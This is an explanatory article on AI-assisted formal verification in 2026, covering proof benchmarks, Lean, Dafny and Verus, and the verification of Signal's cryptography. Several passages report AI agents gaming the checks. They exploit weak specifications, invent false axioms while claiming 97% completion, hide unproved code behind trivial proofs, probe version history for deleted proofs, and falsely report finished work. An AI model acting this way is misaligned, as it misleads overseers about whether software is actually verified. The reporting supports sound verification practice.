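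The researchers had 10,868 tasks left after removing those that did not compile or failed other quality checks. A language model also checked the translations against their sources for conditions that the translator had replaced with something trivial, but it missed some problems. When the researchers inspected a sample of solved tasks by hand, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations. They argue that these tasks are still valid, though not the ones they intended.

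### Adding two binary numbers

One BigNum task asks for a program that adds binary numbers. Each number is a list of bits with the lowest first, so 5 is 1, 0, 1 and 3 is 1, 1. The specification defines what a list is worth. The empty list is worth 0, and a list that starts with the bit *x* and continues with the list *r* is worth *x* + 2 · value(*r*). Given two lists *a* and *b* of zeros and ones, the program must return another such list, with

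value(*result*) = value(*a*) + value(*b*)

For 5 and 3, the list 0, 0, 0, 1 is correct because it is worth 8.

The model receives a file with this specification and holes where the code and proof should go. Then a simple loop begins:

1. The model writes text for every hole.
2. A script searches the text for known ways of cheating.
3. The script inserts the text into the original file and runs the proof checker.
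4. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and its failed attempt, and tries again.

Each model had five attempts per task, or ten for BigNum.

The code is easy to write, since the program can add column by column and carry, as people do on paper. The proof is harder because it has to account for carrying, which the specification doesn't mention. Induction on the specification alone fails after the first column, when there may be a carry. The model therefore has to prove the more general claim that if the program starts with a carry of *c*, the result is worth value(*a*) + value(*b*) + *c*.

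Now the induction works. Let *x* and *y* be the first bits, *a*′ and *b*′ the remaining ones, and *s* = *x* + *y* + *c*. The program writes down *s* mod 2 and carries ⌊*s*/2⌋, which is half of *s*, rounded down. By induction, the rest of the result is worth value(*a*′) + value(*b*′) + ⌊*s*/2⌋. The whole result is worth twice that plus *s* mod 2, which comes to

*s* + 2 · value(*a*′) + 2 · value(*b*′) = value(*a*) + value(*b*) + *c*

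Setting *c* to 0 gives the specification.

Lean also allows a way around all this. Programs can run the function that defines a list's value, so a model can write a program that converts both lists to ordinary numbers, adds them with Lean's built-in addition and converts the sum back. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) includes an attempt in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried this on a related task. Such a program would be correct but useless on a machine that can't already add large numbers. The Dafny version prevents this by marking the function as "ghost", so proofs can use it but running code can't. The same task is therefore harder in one respect in Dafny than in Lean.

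### Best model or all models together

The vericoding success rates that Tegmark cited count a task as solved if any of nine language models solved it. The best single model did considerably worse:

| Test | Best single model | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Vericoding in Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Vericoding in Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Vericoding in Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |
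| DafnyBench, with the code supplied | 89.2% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 96.8% |

Pooling the answers of nine models is more reasonable here than in most AI tests, because the proof checker identifies the right answer and anyone willing to pay for nine models can get the pooled rate. But the reported rise from 68% to 96% on DafnyBench compares a single model with a pool, which makes no sense. The 68% is Claude 3 Opus's score in June 2024, while the 96% is the pooled score. The best single-model score rose from 68% to 89%, so the failure rate fell from 32% to 11%, not to the 4% implied by the pooled score.

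That is still fast progress for little more than a year, though the later test also allowed answers twice as long. DafnyBench is also an easier test, because the model only has to add hints for the solver. The setup makes a large difference. *AxDafny* (2026) cites a score of 86.2% for DafnyPro, a tool built for this work, and 76.2% without the component that supplies extra hints.

### Why the languages differ

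Dafny's advantage is that its solver finds much of the proof. Verus also uses a solver, but its programs use ordinary Rust integers, which have a maximum size, so a proof must show that no calculation exceeds it. Verus is newer, and less of it appears in models' training data. The Lean code in that data is mainly mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof can see what remains to be proved after every step, but the loop gave models this information only after a failed attempt. *AlgoVeri* (2026) distinguishes a "syntax barrier" in Dafny and Verus from a "search barrier" in Lean.

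How much of the gap comes from the languages themselves is hard to tell, because the tasks differ as well. These are the pooled rates for four of the eight sources:

| Source of the tasks | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerifiedCogen, originally in Verus | 95.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| BigNum, originally in Dafny | 48.4% | 4.8% | 12.9% |
| APPS programming exercises | 83.0% | 38.8% | 38.5% |
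| NumPy functions in a special format | 77.9% | 55.8% | 7.6% |

Dafny leads on all eight sources, so its advantage is probably real. The ranking of Verus and Lean is less certain. About a quarter of the Lean tasks were NumPy functions that used a feature of Lean too new for the models to have seen much of it. Without the NumPy tasks in the last row, the pooled rates would be about 40% for Verus and 33% for Lean.

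The Lean rate also excludes 4,006 tasks with weaker specifications, of which the models together solved 41.8%. Including them would raise the rate to about 36%.

Even the same exercise can have very different specifications. Models solved 93.2% of one set of Python exercises in Dafny, where a language model had written the specifications, but only 8.1% in Lean, where the specifications came from CLEVER. CLEVER's specifications can describe the right answer in a form that no program can run, which rules out the kind of shortcut that Claude tried. *AlgoVeri* addresses these differences by setting matching tasks in all three languages.

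### Passing the checker without solving the task

Every proof language has a way to skip a proof temporarily. In Lean, the word "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. In Dafny, a programmer can assume something false, which lets them prove anything. Bursuc and colleagues reject answers that contain such commands. They also keep models from editing the specification, since a model could otherwise replace a difficult condition with "true". They anticipated that a model might hide the specification from the checker by opening a comment in one hole and closing it in a later one, but no model did this.

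These filters can't catch a program that meets a bad specification. One CLEVER task is to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates. Its specification requires the result to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number is in the input and occurs once in the result. The empty list always passes because it contains no numbers, which makes both sides of the condition false. A model wrote a program that returns the empty list for every input, with a valid proof.

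Training can encourage a model to exploit weak specifications. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever the Dafny verifier accepted its programs. Its success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the intended tasks. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model see the verifier's errors and retry, the success rate showed a smaller but more credible rise, from 9.7% to 31.1%.

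*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which AI agents write multi-file Lean projects, reports the most elaborate tricks. One task was to find the length of the shortest route through a network. An agent defined its function as the number that satisfies the specification, which Lean allows even when nobody knows how to compute that number. This made the proof trivial. The agent also added an instruction that makes the computer run an ordinary route-finding algorithm instead, so the proof didn't apply to the code that ran. The unproved algorithm gave the right answer on all 20,440 networks in a test, so testing wouldn't have exposed the trick.

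Ye and colleagues now reject any program with that instruction. They also take a fresh version of the project and copy in only the text an agent was allowed to write. They have Lean list the axioms behind every proof, and they accept only Lean's three standard axioms. They also screen for new definitions that change what a specification means, such as a definition of "less than" that is true of any two numbers.

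The axiom filter rejected 368 results, mostly because agents had told Lean to confirm a claim by running compiled code instead of having the kernel check a proof. Many of those claims may well be true, but accepting them would require trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

### The scores in 2026

Yao, a student of Tegmark's at MIT, reran part of the vericoding benchmark in spring 2026 on 423 Lean tasks from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and VERINA. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them using the original loop, with five attempts and no reasoning before each answer. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks the year before.

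Yao then let the model reason first, remember all its earlier attempts and search Mathlib for useful theorems. With ten calls per task, GPT-5.4 solved 60.3% of the tasks, at about 15 cents each. With 50 calls it solved 95.0%, without pooling results from other models. Some of the improvement may come from training data, since the tasks had been public for months, but that can't explain why the same model did so much better with a better loop. The low Lean scores of 2025 were evidently due to the loop as much as to the models.

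Extra calls helped most on BigNum. GPT-5.4 solved 12 of the 62 tasks within ten calls and 54 within 50, including 22 between the 20th and 30th calls. Yao suspects the model stays with its first strategy for a long time before trying a better one. He tested a remedy in which one copy of the model directs several others to try different approaches. His first version solved only 67.8% of the 423 tasks within 50 calls. A later version worked better on tasks of medium difficulty and used less computation, but the plain loop still did better on the hardest tasks.

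On VERINA alone, GPT-5.4 reached 96.3%. In *Aleph Prover Tops Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* (2026), Logical Intelligence claims 100% for its own system, Aleph, and gives 96.8% for Aristotle, a system from its competitor Harmonic. Both figures come from Logical Intelligence, though it says that VERINA's authors confirmed Aleph's score. It doesn't specify whether Aleph wrote the code as well as the proofs. A perfect score also means less than it seems to, because *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER. Yao left CLEVER out, so his results don't show whether the better loop would also help there.

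### From functions to whole projects

Most tasks in the vericoding benchmark need fewer than 100 lines, usually for a single function. In a real project, a proof about one function relies on definitions and theorems in many other files. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen et al., 2026) contains 500 statements to prove from open-source Lean projects, with the code supplied. The more a proof depended on the rest of the project, directly or through other theorems, the less likely AI was to find it. Systems tuned for mathematics did not adapt well. Showing a model only the relevant parts of the project helped, but models still failed to find many of the proofs. Logical Intelligence claims that Aleph has since proved 94% of a 100-task subset.

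Ye and colleagues gave agents the harder task of writing both the code and its proof. Their 43 projects contain 743 functions and 2,705 specifications, which they adapted from existing software and reviewed by hand. Agents had 90 minutes per project and could run Lean any number of times. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting finished 27 of the 43 projects, at about $67 each. Claude Opus 4.8 finished 8, and two cheaper setups finished 2 each. Ten projects were too hard for every agent, even with working code to start from. Stronger models have come out since August 2026, so these counts are probably out of date.

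GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications and finished well over half of the projects. Its failures were concentrated in a few projects, where many specifications depended on the same missing idea. If failures had been independent, the chance of finishing an average project, which has 63 specifications, would have been 0.873⁶³, or about 1 in 5,000.

One of the unfinished projects, piggybank, shows what kind of idea this is. It is a small blockchain program that holds deposits until its owner "smashes" it. Every agent proved the same 17 specifications and failed on the same 6. The 17 describe a single request. For example, a deposit of a negative amount fails, and only the owner can smash the bank. The other 6 describe the program's whole history, for example that the balance it records always equals the money it holds. To prove these, an agent has to find an invariant, as the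 seL4 team had to for its kernel, and skill at proving facts about single requests is not enough to find one.

Letting AI write the code can make the proof easier, as Tegmark and Omohundro expected. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent had replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one. These agents proved all 250 specifications, compared with only 201 when they used the original algorithms. However, the simpler algorithms were slower. For example, a program could assign 20 workers to 20 jobs as cheaply as possible by trying every assignment. This method is easy to prove correct, but there are 2.4 × 10¹⁸ assignments to try. If people want a fast program, they have to include speed in the specification.

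Cryptographic code already in use is harder still. Tan built Dalek Bench from a project to verify curve25519-dalek, a Rust library that the messaging app Signal relies on. He describes his first results on the benchmark as weak, even though the same methods had worked well on smaller tasks.

Even the projects that agents finished are small by the standards of verified systems. GPT-5.5 typically wrote over 1,000 lines of proof per project for about 65 lines of code, which is less than 1% of the length of seL4's C code. The benchmark contains almost no programs in which several processes run at once, which are common in operating systems and hard to reason about. It also ends when the first version passes, so it doesn't test whether agents can re-verify code after changing it, which took a lot of work for some changes to seL4.

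## Verifying software that people already use

During 2026, several teams used AI to verify software that millions of people already run, most of it cryptographic. By contrast, the programs in Ye and colleagues' benchmark are small, and nobody depends on them.

The most ambitious plan is to verify Signal, a messaging app whose protocol also protects WhatsApp and Google Messages. The Beneficial AI Foundation, which Tegmark works with, and the Lean Focused Research Organization launched the project, called Signal Shot, at a workshop in Paris in April 2026. *Software Verification in Lean* (2026), by Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, describes it as a challenge to the community to verify both the protocol and the app. Cryspen and another verification company, Runtime Verification, intend to contribute.

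A proof about the whole of Signal has to connect several layers. The bottom layer is arithmetic on very large numbers. Next come the cryptographic operations built from that arithmetic, then the protocol, which determines which keys two phones use for each message, and finally the app, which stores and displays the messages. A bug in any layer can expose a message, and a proof about one layer usually assumes the layer below works, so it helps to write all the proofs in one language. Before the launch, *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026) argued for Lean because it has a small kernel and several independent checkers, and because mathematicians have already built much of the mathematics such proofs need.

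### Translating Rust into Lean

Signal's core library, libsignal, is written mostly in Rust, but a Lean proof can only be about something written in Lean, so the Rust code must first be translated. The two main translators are Aeneas and hax.

Rust programs often change values in memory, but Lean functions can only take and return values. Suppose a Rust function adds one to a 32-bit counter. Aeneas turns it into a Lean function that takes the counter's old value and returns either the new value or a failure. It can fail because 4,294,967,295 + 1 does not fit into 32 bits. The theorem to prove is that for every *x* below 4,294,967,295, the function succeeds and returns *x* + 1.

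Some Rust functions give the caller access to a variable instead of returning a value. For example, a function *choose* might give access to *x* if a switch is on and to *y* if it is off. If the switch is on, with *x* = 3 and *y* = 8, the Lean version returns 3 and a second function, which takes the caller's final value *z* and returns the pair (*z*, 8). If the caller adds one, *z* is 4, so *x* becomes 4 and *y* stays 8, and the proof no longer has to mention memory.

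The translation is faithful because the Rust compiler prevents any part of a program from reading or changing a variable while another part is able to change it. In C, a second pointer could alter the counter halfway through the function, and every proof would have to rule that out. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) identifies Rust's guarantee as the main benefit of starting from that language.

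The translators cover only part of Rust. Tan's Dalek Bench comes from a project that uses Aeneas to translate curve25519-dalek. Aeneas couldn't reliably handle some of the library's code, so the project left that code out or rewrote it first. A proof about rewritten code doesn't automatically hold for the original. *Scaling Verification* aims to verify the code exactly as the programmer wrote it, and extends Aeneas to do so, for instance to handle code that the compiler adapts to different processors.

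The translator also becomes part of the trusted base, alongside the Rust compiler. If Aeneas mistranslates a line, Lean will still accept a valid proof, but the proof will be about a different program from the one people run. Slides by Tegmark (2026) for the Paris workshop describe tools that help people see what they are trusting. One tool lists the Rust functions, another lists the Lean theorems, and a third matches them up. The resulting map marks every axiom and every missing proof, with a reason for each.

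### Half a day on curve25519-dalek

Signal uses curve25519-dalek for calculations with points on an elliptic curve. The coordinates of these points are whole numbers below *p* = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, and arithmetic on them keeps only the remainder after division by *p*. These numbers are too long for a 64-bit word, so on 64-bit machines the library splits each one into five 51-bit pieces.

Dividing by *p* would be slow, so the library uses the fact that 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by *p*. It can multiply everything above the lowest 255 bits by 19 and add the result to those lowest bits. The same trick works for 97, which is 100 − 3. The number 254 is two hundreds plus 54, so its remainder on division by 97 is 2 × 3 + 54 = 60. A proof has to show that every such shortcut preserves the remainder and that no piece ever becomes too large for the machine word that holds it.

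Three people had already verified the library in Verus, in what they describe as a focused five-month effort. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a new proof, which an AI agent wrote without changing the Rust code. The proof took 11.4 hours and cost $466.99 in fees for the model, Claude Fable 5.

Sun and colleagues gave the agent a lot to start from. It had a contract for each public function, stating what the function guarantees to its callers. It also had a trusted library of definitions, axioms and facts about arithmetic, so it could rely on arithmetic modulo *p* without proving it. The researchers also divided the work into modules and decided the order in which the agent should tackle them.

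The agent had to work out and prove the intermediate claims connecting each contract to the trusted library. For example, one function compresses a point on the curve into a string of bytes. The contract defines which bytes are correct, and the library covers the arithmetic. The agent worked out and proved the claims for four groups of functions, called Edwards, Montgomery, Ristretto and scalar. At one point it wrote a false intermediate claim, found a counterexample and corrected the claim.

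The finished proof passed 2,031 checks in Verus without an error. It relied on 48 axioms, all from the trusted library. The agent wrote 196 proof functions, compared with 235 in the human proof, and needed about half as many lines. Since the human proof is in a public repository, the model might have seen it in training. But only 88 of the agent's proof functions have the same name and source file as a human one, so it doesn't seem to have copied the proof wholesale.

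Sun and colleagues warn against comparing 11.4 hours directly with five months. The five months are calendar time, and the 11.4 hours leave out all the preparation. They also developed their system on this same library, and spent $1,452 on an early attempt from which they learned what to fix. AI evidently saved a lot of labour here, but nobody has measured how much.

In the first of two other runs, Sun and colleagues kept every specification but deleted the proofs throughout the library, including those about arithmetic modulo *p*. Claude Opus 4.8 restored 1,430 of the 1,433 proofs for $748. Eight proofs were unfinished in the human version, and the agent completed five of them. This run is better evidence that AI can prove given statements across a whole library than the headline run is, but the agent didn't have to invent the intermediate claims.

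The second run used a different library, an implementation of the ChaCha20 cipher that nobody had verified before. People first wrote the published standard as a formal specification, and the agent then took 15 minutes and $4.14 to prove that the code met it. The code was small, and the proof covers only the general version, not the faster versions for particular processors.

These proofs show that the functions compute the right results, but not that the cryptography itself is secure. They also don't show that the functions take the same time for every secret key, and attackers can sometimes work out a key by measuring small differences in time.

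### Eleven invented axioms

In the early attempt, the agent reported that it had finished 97.1% of the proofs, and Verus had accepted them. But when people audited the library, they found that 11 of the proofs rested on axioms the agent had made up, and 10 of these axioms were false for some inputs. Under the most extreme one, any string of bytes is the compressed form of any point, so one could prove the compression function correct even if it always returned zeros. Another five proofs worked in their own module but broke proofs elsewhere.

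In a fresh session, the same model proved correct versions of all 11 claims for $45, so the inventions did not come from a lack of ability. Sun and colleagues traced them to long sessions in which the agent kept rereading its own growing notes.

At that stage, most of the rules were only instructions to the agent, and it broke two of them by adding axioms and breaking other modules. Software enforced one rule by checking that the specification being proved hadn't changed, and that rule held through all 451 rounds. The later system therefore has eight automatic checks, including ones that reject new axioms, changes to the checking tools, and attempts to recover the deleted proofs from the project's version history.

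The last of these was a sensible precaution. When Sun and colleagues gave the main task to the same model without their system, it probed the version history 38 times and tried five times to fetch something from outside, though the sealed environment blocked every attempt. After 7.4 hours and $1,117, it reported that it had finished, but the library still had seven errors.

Correct pieces can also fail when combined. In one test, agents worked on separate parts of a file with 23 lemmas and proved 11 of them. Verus accepted each group on its own but rejected the combined file because some of the lemmas now relied on one another in a circle, with each proof assuming that the others held. To catch such mistakes, someone has to check the pieces again after combining them.

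### AlphaProof Code

In *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini*, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) announced in November that Google DeepMind had used a system of AI agents called AlphaProof Code to verify Signal's core cryptographic protections "down to machine instructions". The work took four weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026).

Among these protections is the way Signal keeps changing its keys. In a simplified version, each phone computes the next key from the current one:

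*kₙ*₊₁ = *H*(*kₙ*)

The function *H* is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals *k*₅ can't work out *k*₄, so earlier messages stay secret. But the thief can compute *k*₆ and every later key. The phones therefore keep mixing in secrets from new exchanges, after which the thief can't compute the new keys unless he still has access to one of the phones.

Signal's current version of this scheme, the Triple Ratchet, includes a key exchange designed to withstand quantum computers. A separate procedure called PQXDH sets up the first shared secret, even if the recipient is offline. Libnanews' *Signal* reports that the proofs cover both, and that the proven properties include confidentiality, authentication and protection after certain key thefts. When the two people authenticate each other, PQXDH still depends on an older assumption that does not hold against quantum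 computers.

DeepMind's proofs are about a compiled program for 64-bit Arm processors, not about Rust code. This removes the Rust compiler from the trusted base, as the later seL4 work did for the C compiler, and there is no need for a translator such as Aeneas. Instead, someone has to describe in Lean what the processor does. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* gives the order of work:

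1. People set the scope and wrote instructions for the agents.
2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of the processor's instructions, its memory and the relevant parts of Linux.
3. People and agents wrote specifications for Signal's cryptography, and agents produced about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to connect that reasoning to the instructions in the compiled program.

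DeepMind's summary gives only "over three million lines", while several press reports give about 6.5 million. Lean checks these lines, so nobody has to read them. DeepMind's researchers found that specifications took more effort than proofs.

People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the machine, according to Libnanews. That is only 0.4% of the total, but three times the length of seL4's C code. ETV Bharat reports that experts reviewed every specification. Agents also audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to look at. If that means 1% of the Lean code, it is 65,000 lines. Lean already rejects invalid proofs, so people don't have to rely on agents to find them. The agents' choice of what to flag matters more for definitions that are formally valid but don't mean what the experts intended.

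Descriptions of a processor can be wrong. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (February 2026) reported that a cryptographic library Cryspen had partly verified relied on a false description of some fast instructions for Intel-style processors, which made the proofs that used it unsound. Symbolic Software had published eight reports of flaws in Cryspen's libraries within two weeks and was hardly a neutral observer, but the invented axioms posed the same danger.

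DeepMind tested its specifications by putting two old bugs, which Signal had fixed long ago, back into a copy of the code. ETV Bharat reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. If the agents had only failed to prove it secure, they might have given up too early. The proofs of insecurity show that the specifications exclude these two bugs, unlike the first sorting specification, which allowed a program that always returns the empty list. However, two bugs are a small sample, and both were already known.

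### Which part of Signal is verified

Press accounts disagree about how much of the code behind Signal's encryption DeepMind verified. Tom's Hardware calls the result a "complete formal proof" of the code. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol*, relaying a report by Ars Technica, says the work covered individual parts.

The narrower account of what was verified is right. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) specifies that the verified program was a harness, a small program built to exercise libsignal, and that it covered one-to-one sessions and messages. The proof therefore excludes group chats. It also excludes the low-level cryptography, because it assumes that those operations meet their contracts. The proof is "complete" only in that it connects the security properties to the machine instructions for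 this part of the protocol.

The harness also ran on Linux, not inside the app on a phone. A proof about one compiled program doesn't cover another company's software, though ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp. As Tom's Hardware points out, the proof also wouldn't stop someone from adding code to the app that copies every message.

Kohli and Chaudhuri nevertheless say that nobody had verified the implementation of such a widely used protocol before, with or without AI. The agents found no new flaws in it. Google did the work for free and hasn't disclosed what it cost. UA.News reports that earlier verification work at Signal made Google's work faster.

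DeepMind assumed that the low-level cryptography works, and Sun and colleagues proved things about low-level cryptography. It is tempting to join the two results, but they don't fit together yet:

| Layer of Signal | Who verified it in 2026 | Form of the code | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic modulo *p* | Sun and colleagues, except for a few proofs | Rust | Verus |
| Operations on the curve | Sun and colleagues | Rust | Verus |
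| Protocol for one-to-one messages | DeepMind | Compiled program | Lean |
| The app | Nobody | | |

To connect the second row to the third, someone would have to restate the Verus results in Lean and show that the compiled program behaves like the Rust code. Signal Shot's plan to do everything in Lean would remove the need for the restatement. Some assumptions will remain in any case. For example, Signal's security depends on attackers being unable to efficiently recover a secret key from a public one on this curve, which nobody has proved.

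### Other libraries

Aeneas is also used on SymCrypt, the Windows cryptographic library that Microsoft is partly rewriting in Rust. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* describes how to use Aeneas on cryptographic code, with AI agents to reduce the work of writing and maintaining the proofs.

In this project, agents write the lemmas, the invariants and the proofs. The team keeps its specifications close to the published standards and sometimes rewrites a theorem to make it easier for people to review, even if the proof gets longer. This is sensible once proofs are easy to produce, because people still have to read the theorems.

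Some blockchains rely on zkVMs, programs that prove a computation was done correctly so that others don't have to repeat it. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that an error in a single step can silently invalidate every proof a zkVM produces. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated parts of two zkVMs into Lean. Logical Intelligence's Aleph then proved two lemmas about the translated code. These proofs are useful but fall far short of verifying either system.

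A project by Anthropic and the start-up Theorem in October 2026 covered 123 open-source libraries. The number of libraries is a poor measure of such work, because the effort each one takes depends heavily on the property being proved. "Never reads outside its own memory" means the same thing for every library, so AI can try to prove it for hundreds of them, whereas "decodes every image correctly" requires a separate specification for each image format.

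### Keeping proofs valid

A proof applies to one version of a program. When the program changes, somebody has to check whether the proof still holds and repair it if it doesn't. Even a small change can require a lot of repair, as with seL4.

The tools change as well. A new version of Lean's library may rename a theorem the proof cites. A new version of a solver may search in a different order and run out of time on a claim it used to prove in a second. The program is as correct as before, and the old proof still passes with the old tools. But a team that never updates its tools will eventually be unable to verify new code that needs newer versions.

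Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that Signal already uses for the core of SPQR, the quantum-resistant part of the Triple Ratchet. The proofs run automatically whenever an engineer changes the code, and engineers get a warning if the change might, for example, make the program crash. Cryspen says Signal's own engineers can maintain and extend the proofs as part of their normal work. Klaus and colleagues plan to go further by running AI provers on every new gap, so that reviewers can see which gaps are closed before they read the code.

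Proofs by AI may be harder to maintain than proofs by people, though Sun and colleagues call this an open question. They compared the two for curve25519-dalek and found that the agent asked the solver to handle nonlinear arithmetic 409 times, while people did so 92 times. In one file, the people wrote out a long chain of small algebraic steps, and if a code change breaks one of them, Verus points to it. The agent's version gives the solver a few big problems of a kind that no algorithm can always solve. If the solver runs out of time, the error message may not show what went wrong.

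It may matter less if AI can write a new proof each time. At $467 per proof, monthly proofs would cost about $5,600 a year, much less than an engineer's salary. This assumes that the agent succeeds every month and that the contracts and the trusted library stay the same. When either changes, people have to decide what the new version should be.

Proofs about compiled programs will probably need the most upkeep. A new version of the compiler can change instructions throughout the program even if nobody has touched the source code, and most of DeepMind's 6.5 million lines are about individual instructions. Signal's users will benefit only if agents can redo the proofs for each release of the app.

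### Code that people designed

In the Signal projects, people had designed the algorithms and written the code before any AI began a proof, and nobody extracted anything from a neural network. The projects therefore provide a lot of evidence about one of the four tasks in Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, proving that code meets its specification, but very little about finding the algorithm.

The proofs in these projects were in one way harder than those the proposal requires. The agents couldn't replace the code with something simpler, as some of Ye and colleagues' agents did, so they had to deal with shortcuts such as the trick with 19, which make the code faster but the proof longer.

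They were easier in another way, because cryptographers already knew what the software was supposed to do. ChaCha20 has a public standard that defines its output exactly, and researchers have studied the mathematics of elliptic curves for decades. An algorithm discovered by a neural network might have no standard, so people would have to write its specification from scratch.

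## What a specification leaves out

AlphaProof Code's agents wrote millions of lines of proof about Signal, while the Google DeepMind researchers spent most of their effort on specifications. They concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

Specifications become a larger share of the work partly because AI speeds up the proofs. Suppose a project needs 80 weeks for proofs and 20 for specifications. If AI makes the proofs a hundred times faster, specifications go from 20% of the work to 96%, though they are no harder to write than before.

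An AI system that writes an invalid proof gets an error message and can try again for as long as someone pays for it. Mistakes in a specification often produce no error message, because to find them a computer would have to compare the specification with what people want, and they haven't written that down in a formal language anywhere else.

On the VERINA benchmark in 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, wrote a sound and complete specification for 51.0% of the tasks in one attempt, but a successful proof for only 3.6%. By spring 2026, GPT-5.4 was solving nearly all the tasks that ask for code and a proof, but it could retry after each error, and there is no equivalent process for specifications.

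Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes the same bottleneck in a smaller project. To formalize a paper in Lean, the team first needed definitions and theorem statements that people could compare with the paper by hand. Claude's versions worked but read poorly, so the team spent most of its time revising them until an auditor could follow every line.

A specification can fail in four ways. It may accept a useless program, state the wrong requirement, omit something that matters, or rely on a false assumption about the program's environment.

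### Useless programs that pass

In the vericoding benchmark, a program can satisfy a specification for sorting a list and removing duplicates by always returning an empty list. Bursuc and colleagues examined a sample of their translated specifications and found that some had trivial solutions because the AI translator had dropped a condition, and others because the human author had left one out.

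Closing such a gap can be harder than it looks. Suppose the specification of a compression tool requires only that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. A program that returns every file unchanged meets this specification.

No lossless compression tool can shorten every file, so a specification can't require it. There are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, so at least two files would have the same compressed version, and the tool couldn't restore both. People want a tool that greatly shrinks the files they have, but nobody has a formal definition of those files. Engineers can therefore prove that the tool loses no data, but they have to measure how much space it saves.

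### The wrong requirement

A specification can also describe a sensible program that isn't the one people wanted. This seems to have happened in libcrux, a Cryspen library that people use. It contains a verified version of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on a secret key that is intended to resist attacks by quantum computers. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reported three bugs in the verified code and located two of them in the formal specification of ML-KEM itself. If that is right, the proofs were valid and the code correctly implemented a mistaken specification.

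Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time. Cryspen maintains in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that bugs have repeatedly appeared in the unverified parts of its projects, while large verified components have remained free of them.

Mistakes about whom to trust are especially easy to write into a specification. For example, a payroll system's specification might let any computer on the company's network change salaries. Engineers could prove that nobody outside the network can change them, but an intruder on one office laptop still could. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) points out that a valid proof does not correct this kind of error, though writing the specification at least forces people to state whom they trust.

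The article also notes that when existing code fails its proof shortly before a release, the company can weaken the specification until the proof goes through instead of fixing the code. This is easy to mistake for sound engineering judgement, so the article recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to code.

### Time, memory and other omissions

The specification for a program that checks an eight-letter password might require it to answer "yes" exactly when the typed password equals the stored one. This determines the right answer for every possible input. An obvious way to meet the specification is to compare the letters from left to right and stop at the first difference.

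The specification determines every answer the program gives, but not how long it takes, and the program takes longer when more letters at the start of a guess are right. An attacker with a precise enough clock can therefore find the password one letter at a time, in at most 8 × 26 = 208 guesses instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

The compression tool lean-zip comes with a Lean proof that decompression exactly reverses compression. A researcher had a Claude agent attack the tool with over 105 million automated test runs, and the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it did find a way to make lean-zip run out of memory and stop working. The fault was in the code that reads an archive's structure, which nobody had verified.

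### False assumptions

The same agent found a worse bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that compiled Lean programs need. In every version of Lean released up to then, the runtime could write past the end of the memory it had reserved. The bug didn't affect the kernel that checks proofs, so the theorem about lean-zip was still true, but the theorem only covers how the program behaves when the runtime works correctly.

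Kernels can fail too. A security notice on Openwall (2026) reports that in July 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel made it accept a false proof, which an independent checker also accepted.

Other verification tools have had many more bugs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that researchers found fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs, by testing it with randomly generated C programs. The article describes as particularly insidious any bugs in a verifying compiler, which translates verified source code into instructions. If the compiler silently produces wrong instructions, neither the proof nor a review of the source code will reveal the problem.

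Sometimes people wrongly assume that the proof matches the program. Category Labs, which works on the Monad blockchain, proved properties of a model of one feature and reports that such a proof can miss bugs where the real code differs from the model. Anthropic's FlashProve, a prototype that proves which language model wrote a given reply, exists as a paper, a protocol in Lean and running code. Anthropic doesn't promise that all three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), so someone has to check the Lean statements by hand.

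In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues studied three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to provide one service. They found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were in unverified code that connects the systems' protocols to the operating system and the network, and the rest were in specifications and verification tools. They found none in the protocols themselves, which the developers had proved correct.

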